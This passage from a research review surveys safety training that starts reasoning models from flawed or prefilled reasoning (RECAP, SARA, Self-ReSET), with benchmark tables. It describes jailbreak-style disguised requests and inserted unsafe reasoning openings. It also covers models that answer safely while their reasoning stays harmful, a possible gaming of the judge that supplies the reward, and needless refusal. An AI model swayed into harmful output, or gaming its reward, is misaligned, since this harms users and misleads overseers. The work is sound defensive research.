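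*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more directly, but uses explored states as goals instead of starts. An explorer takes random actions, and the agent practises reaching some of the resulting states from the ordinary start. The agent then trains on normal tasks. On unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% with the extra stage and 85.8% without it. A second experiment controls for the additional training this stage involves. Before training in ALFWorld, agents spent an equal number of steps in ScienceWorld, a simulator of science experiments. Those that practised reaching explored states there later averaged 89.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 86.9% for those that practised ScienceWorld's normal tasks.

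The evidence for screen-operating agents is more limited. Lei and colleagues trained one on explored states in a set of phone applications, and its score on 117 tasks in the same environment rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, a gain of about four tasks.

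## Safety training that starts from flawed reasoning

PrefixRL and SPROUT mostly start a model from states where it is more likely to succeed. Safety training can also benefit from starting the model in states where its reasoning has already begun to go wrong.

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it gives a final answer. In ordinary safety training, it reasons from scratch about each request and earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. As the model improves, it recognises most harmful requests within a few sentences. It then seldom gets far into unsafe reasoning, so it gets little practice at turning back, much as the agent that walks along the top row of the 5×5 grid stops seeing the other cells. But a model in use can still end up partway through unsafe reasoning, because a disguised request may mislead it and some interfaces let the user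 write the beginning of its reasoning.

### How far an opening sways a model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how well models recover without special training. They gave six models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. Five of the models were "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had trained on its outputs. Each model answered once on its own and twice after an inserted opening, which was the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about the same request. One opening came from the least safe distilled model and the other from the safest. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

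| Model | No inserted text | Opening from the least safe model | Opening from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

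Peng and colleagues report that scores for the other four distilled models fell by an average of 36.4% with the unsafe openings and rose by an average of 91.7% with the safer ones. These figures average each model's relative change, and the smallest model accounts for most of the rise because its score more than tripled. In percentage points, the average drop is 21 and the average rise is 20.

The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest of the distilled models when it reasoned from scratch, but its safety fell the most when it had to continue unsafe reasoning. A good score from the ordinary start is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover from unsafe reasoning. Qwen3 did worse even when it continued the safer opening, which came from a model less safe than Qwen3. The models tended to match the quality of the text they continued, and Peng and colleagues found a weaker form of this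 tendency in maths.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, studied this failure in models that also accept images. After a disguised request misled a model, they sampled up to 20 versions of its next reasoning step and kept the one that a safety classifier rated highest. Even that version usually fell short of the safety threshold, but two samples were enough to reach it when they inserted a short reminder to think safely. The reminders cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 69% to 6% on one benchmark, and adding them in the first one to three steps was typically sufficient.

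So these models could write safe continuations but almost never did so unprompted. Flawed starts, like hard maths problems, are useful for training only if the model sometimes succeeds from them, and most of the models in the table did.

### How RECAP works

Peng and colleagues built a training method around such starts, called Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling (RECAP), which first appeared in October 2025. It has five steps:

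1. Have a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training reason about each harmful request five times. Keep a version that a classifier labels unsafe, or the least safe one if it labels none of them unsafe.
2. Fine-tune a copy of that model on safety data alone, so that it refuses too readily, and collect its overcautious reasoning about harmless requests.
3. Insert the first 500 words of this reasoning after half of the training requests, and leave the other half unchanged.
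4. Let the model being trained continue each one 16 times. Score only the final answer, for safety if the request is harmful and for helpfulness if it is harmless.
5. Update the model with DAPO, leaving out the inserted text as PrefixRL does, so the model never trains on writing the flawed openings itself.

In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model's attempt begins with inserted reasoning that the request is unsafe and the model should refuse. The model earns full reward only if it sets this reasoning aside and explains how to stop the program. Nobody has to write an example recovery for the model to imitate, because the reward depends only on how the attempt ends.

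### Why it uses both kinds of opening

If only harmful requests came with flawed openings, the right correction would always be to refuse, and the model could learn to refuse whenever its reasoning seemed doubtful. When harmless requests come with overcautious openings, the right correction is to comply, so the model has to consider the request itself.

With both kinds, the model could still earn full reward on these prompts by always doing the opposite of what the opening suggests. The unchanged prompts discourage this rule because the model writes its own opening there, and that opening is often right.

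The experimental evidence for using both kinds of opening is weaker than the argument for it. In smaller experiments, Peng and colleagues inserted openings only for harmful requests. As the share of these requests with an opening rose from 25% to 100%, the model's rate of helping with harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest test fell from 96.0% to 89.8%, as expected. At a share of 50%, however, the rate was 92.0%, about the same as the full method's 91.9%, although the full method used a different mixture of training prompts. No experiment removes the overcautious openings while keeping everything else the same.

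### Safety, needless refusal and maths

The main experiments trained two of the distilled models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that invite needless refusal, and 3,000 maths problems with no inserted text. The table compares RECAP with DAPO on the same prompts. WildJailbreak and Fortress disguise harmful requests, for example as role-play, and the test inserts no text into the model's reasoning. All scores are percentages, and higher is better:

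| Test | Llama 8B, untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen 14B, untrained | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with unsafe openings | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress, harmful | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
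| Fortress, harmless | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024, within 16 attempts | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The large gain with unsafe openings is unsurprising because RECAP trains on similar text, although the test openings come from a different model. The gains of 12 to 18 points on disguised requests are more informative because they show that training from flawed starts also helps when the model starts normally. On tests without inserted text, DAPO scored higher than RECAP early in training, but RECAP overtook it later.

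DAPO made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests, and RECAP avoided this. Training the model to imitate STAR-1, a curated set of safe reasoning, also made it refuse more harmless requests. This raised its WildJailbreak score to 75.5% but lowered its XSTest score to 78.4%. RECAP did not visibly harm maths performance, and its answers used about as many tokens as DAPO's.

### Share, length and source of the openings

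The smaller experiments used the Llama model. Trained without openings, it gave safe answers to 69% of WildJailbreak requests. This changed to 67% when 25% of the harmful training requests had openings, 79% when half did, 86% when 75% did and 80% when all did. The smallest share didn't help on this test. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop at 100% to the model never practising how to begin safe reasoning by itself, which is another reason to keep ordinary starts in the mixture.

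Safety on WildJailbreak rose from 74% with 100-word openings to 84% with 500-word openings, then fell to 81% at 700 words. Helpfulness on XSTest hardly changed up to 500 words but dropped to 87% at 700.

The source of the opening mattered most. On one set of prompts, the WildJailbreak score was 89.5% after training with unsafe openings, 63.4% without openings, and 33.9% with safe openings. A model that receives a safe opening can earn the reward by continuing it, so it doesn't learn to produce safe reasoning or to correct unsafe reasoning.

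Starting from flawed reasoning is compatible with PrefixRL, which depends on correct prefixes, because the two methods address different problems. PrefixRL is meant for problems on which nearly every attempt fails. On openly harmful requests, a partly trained model soon succeeds nearly every time, and a flawed opening restores the learning signal by making some attempts fail.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

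If training rewards only the final answer, a model can learn to answer safely without correcting its reasoning. In one test, Peng and colleagues replaced all of the model's reasoning with unsafe text, so that it had to answer immediately. The RECAP-trained Llama model still gave safe answers 98% of the time. That is good protection, but the model can't have achieved it by correcting its reasoning, because it wrote none of its own.

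Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, retrained an 8-billion-parameter model with RECAP and judged its reasoning separately from its answers. After unsafe openings, 99.4% of the answers were safe, but only 57.8% of the reasoning traces showed awareness of the harm. Before RECAP training, the figures were 87.9% and 53.4%, so most of the improvement was in the answers. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning traces showing awareness rose much more, from 32.9% to 70.9%. Even when the answer is safe, a user who can read the reasoning may find harmful information in it.

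The alternative that Zhou and colleagues propose, Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), gives half of the reward for the answer and half for the reasoning. The reasoning half is a safety score multiplied by

1 − k/N,

where N is the number of sentences and k is the number before the first one that recognises the harm and changes course. If that happens after 5 of 20 sentences, the factor is 0.75. If it never happens, the factor is 0.

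On the 8-billion-parameter model, SARA raised awareness in the reasoning to 75.1%, while safe answers fell slightly to 97.4%. But the judge used in the test to detect sentences showing awareness also supplies part of the training reward, so the model may partly have learned to write sentences that this judge accepts.

### Self-ReSET: starting from the model's own errors

RECAP prepares its openings before training and never changes them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, instead collect starting points from the model during training:

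1. Let the model attempt ordinary training requests, and have a second model, the guard, label its reasoning token by token.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, cut the reasoning at the first flagged token and save it with the request.
3. Keep the 256 most recent of these starts, discarding the oldest as new ones arrive.
4. Train from saved starts whenever there are any, and otherwise from ordinary requests. Reward safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

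Attempts that begin from a saved start don't produce further starts, which prevents errors from building on one another. The method resembles the restart memory of Tavakoli and colleagues, but it keeps only states where something has gone wrong. Because the guard flags unsafe reasoning, the memory contains no overcautious openings. Only the reward on ordinary harmless requests discourages the model from refusing needlessly.

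Zhang and colleagues compared this with DAPO and with their own version of RECAP, whose code was not yet public. They also tested recovery directly by collecting unsafe reasoning that the models had produced on WildJailbreak and making them continue from its first 50 tokens or from the end. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, or of helpful ones for XSTest:

| Model | Test | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
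|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| | From 50 unsafe tokens | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| | From complete unsafe reasoning | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | WildJailbreak | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| | From 50 unsafe tokens | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| | From complete unsafe reasoning | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
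| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| | From 50 unsafe tokens | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| | From complete unsafe reasoning | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET did better than RECAP in every row, and its XSTest scores suggest that overcautious openings aren't essential. Zhang and colleagues argue that text written in advance by another model covers few of the errors that the model being trained makes.

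The results for the 7-billion-parameter model complicate this explanation. RECAP's unsafe openings came from that same model before training, so the gap can't be explained by a different model having written them. Self-ReSET's starts also keep up with the model's current errors, end where the trouble begins instead of after 500 words, and take priority over ordinary requests. The experiments don't separate the effects of these factors.

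The comparison may also understate how well RECAP works. On Qwen3 8B, RECAP did slightly worse than DAPO on WildJailbreak, whereas Peng and colleagues found a ten-point gain on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two groups used different training prompts and judges.

### From inserted errors to the model's own

Recovery learned from inserted text carries over to a model's own errors, but only partly. Peng and colleagues found that, with no text inserted, their RECAP-trained model reconsidered its reasoning in 74% of its WildJailbreak attempts, compared with 44% for the DAPO-trained model. When an unsafe opening was inserted, 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own text, so the model isn't just reacting to the end of the inserted text.

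The tests by Zhang and colleagues are harder because they use disguised requests that a model has already handled wrongly. When the models started from complete unsafe reasoning, RECAP's recovery rate was nearly double DAPO's on the Llama model but almost the same as DAPO's on the other two. Recovery rates near 99% on direct requests therefore overstate how well RECAP works in general.

Self-ReSET usually failed to produce safe answers in another test, where the reasoning gradually made a harmful request look legitimate. Its answers were safe in 23.5% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter model and 37% on the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

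One likely cause is that the method can train the model only on errors that its guard detects. Zhang and colleagues checked the guard against GPT-4o's labels on 2,935 partial reasoning traces. By those labels, 94% of the traces it flagged were unsafe, but it missed about a third of the unsafe traces (904). Like KataGo's seeded positions, the saved starts protect mainly against weaknesses that someone or something has recognised.

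### Longer conversations and agents

Flawed reasoning in earlier turns of a conversation can also sway a model's later answers. Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) found in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* that training on such conversations helps.

Neither RECAP nor Self-ReSET tests agents that use tools over many steps, and there is reason to doubt the skill would transfer to them automatically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on scenarios close to a test of agent misbehaviour improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. It also found that safety training based almost entirely on chat was not enough for agents, and that adding tools to the training environments helped even when the requests didn't need them.

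Recovery is also a different task for an agent. A chatbot that reasons badly can still refuse before anyone sees an answer, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email. It then has to stop, undo what it can and report the rest. If the reward depended only on the final message, an agent that did the damage and then declined to continue would earn full reward. To practise recovery, an agent would need to start in a sandbox restored to a state where something has already gone wrong, and its reward would have to depend on both the state of the machine and what it writes.
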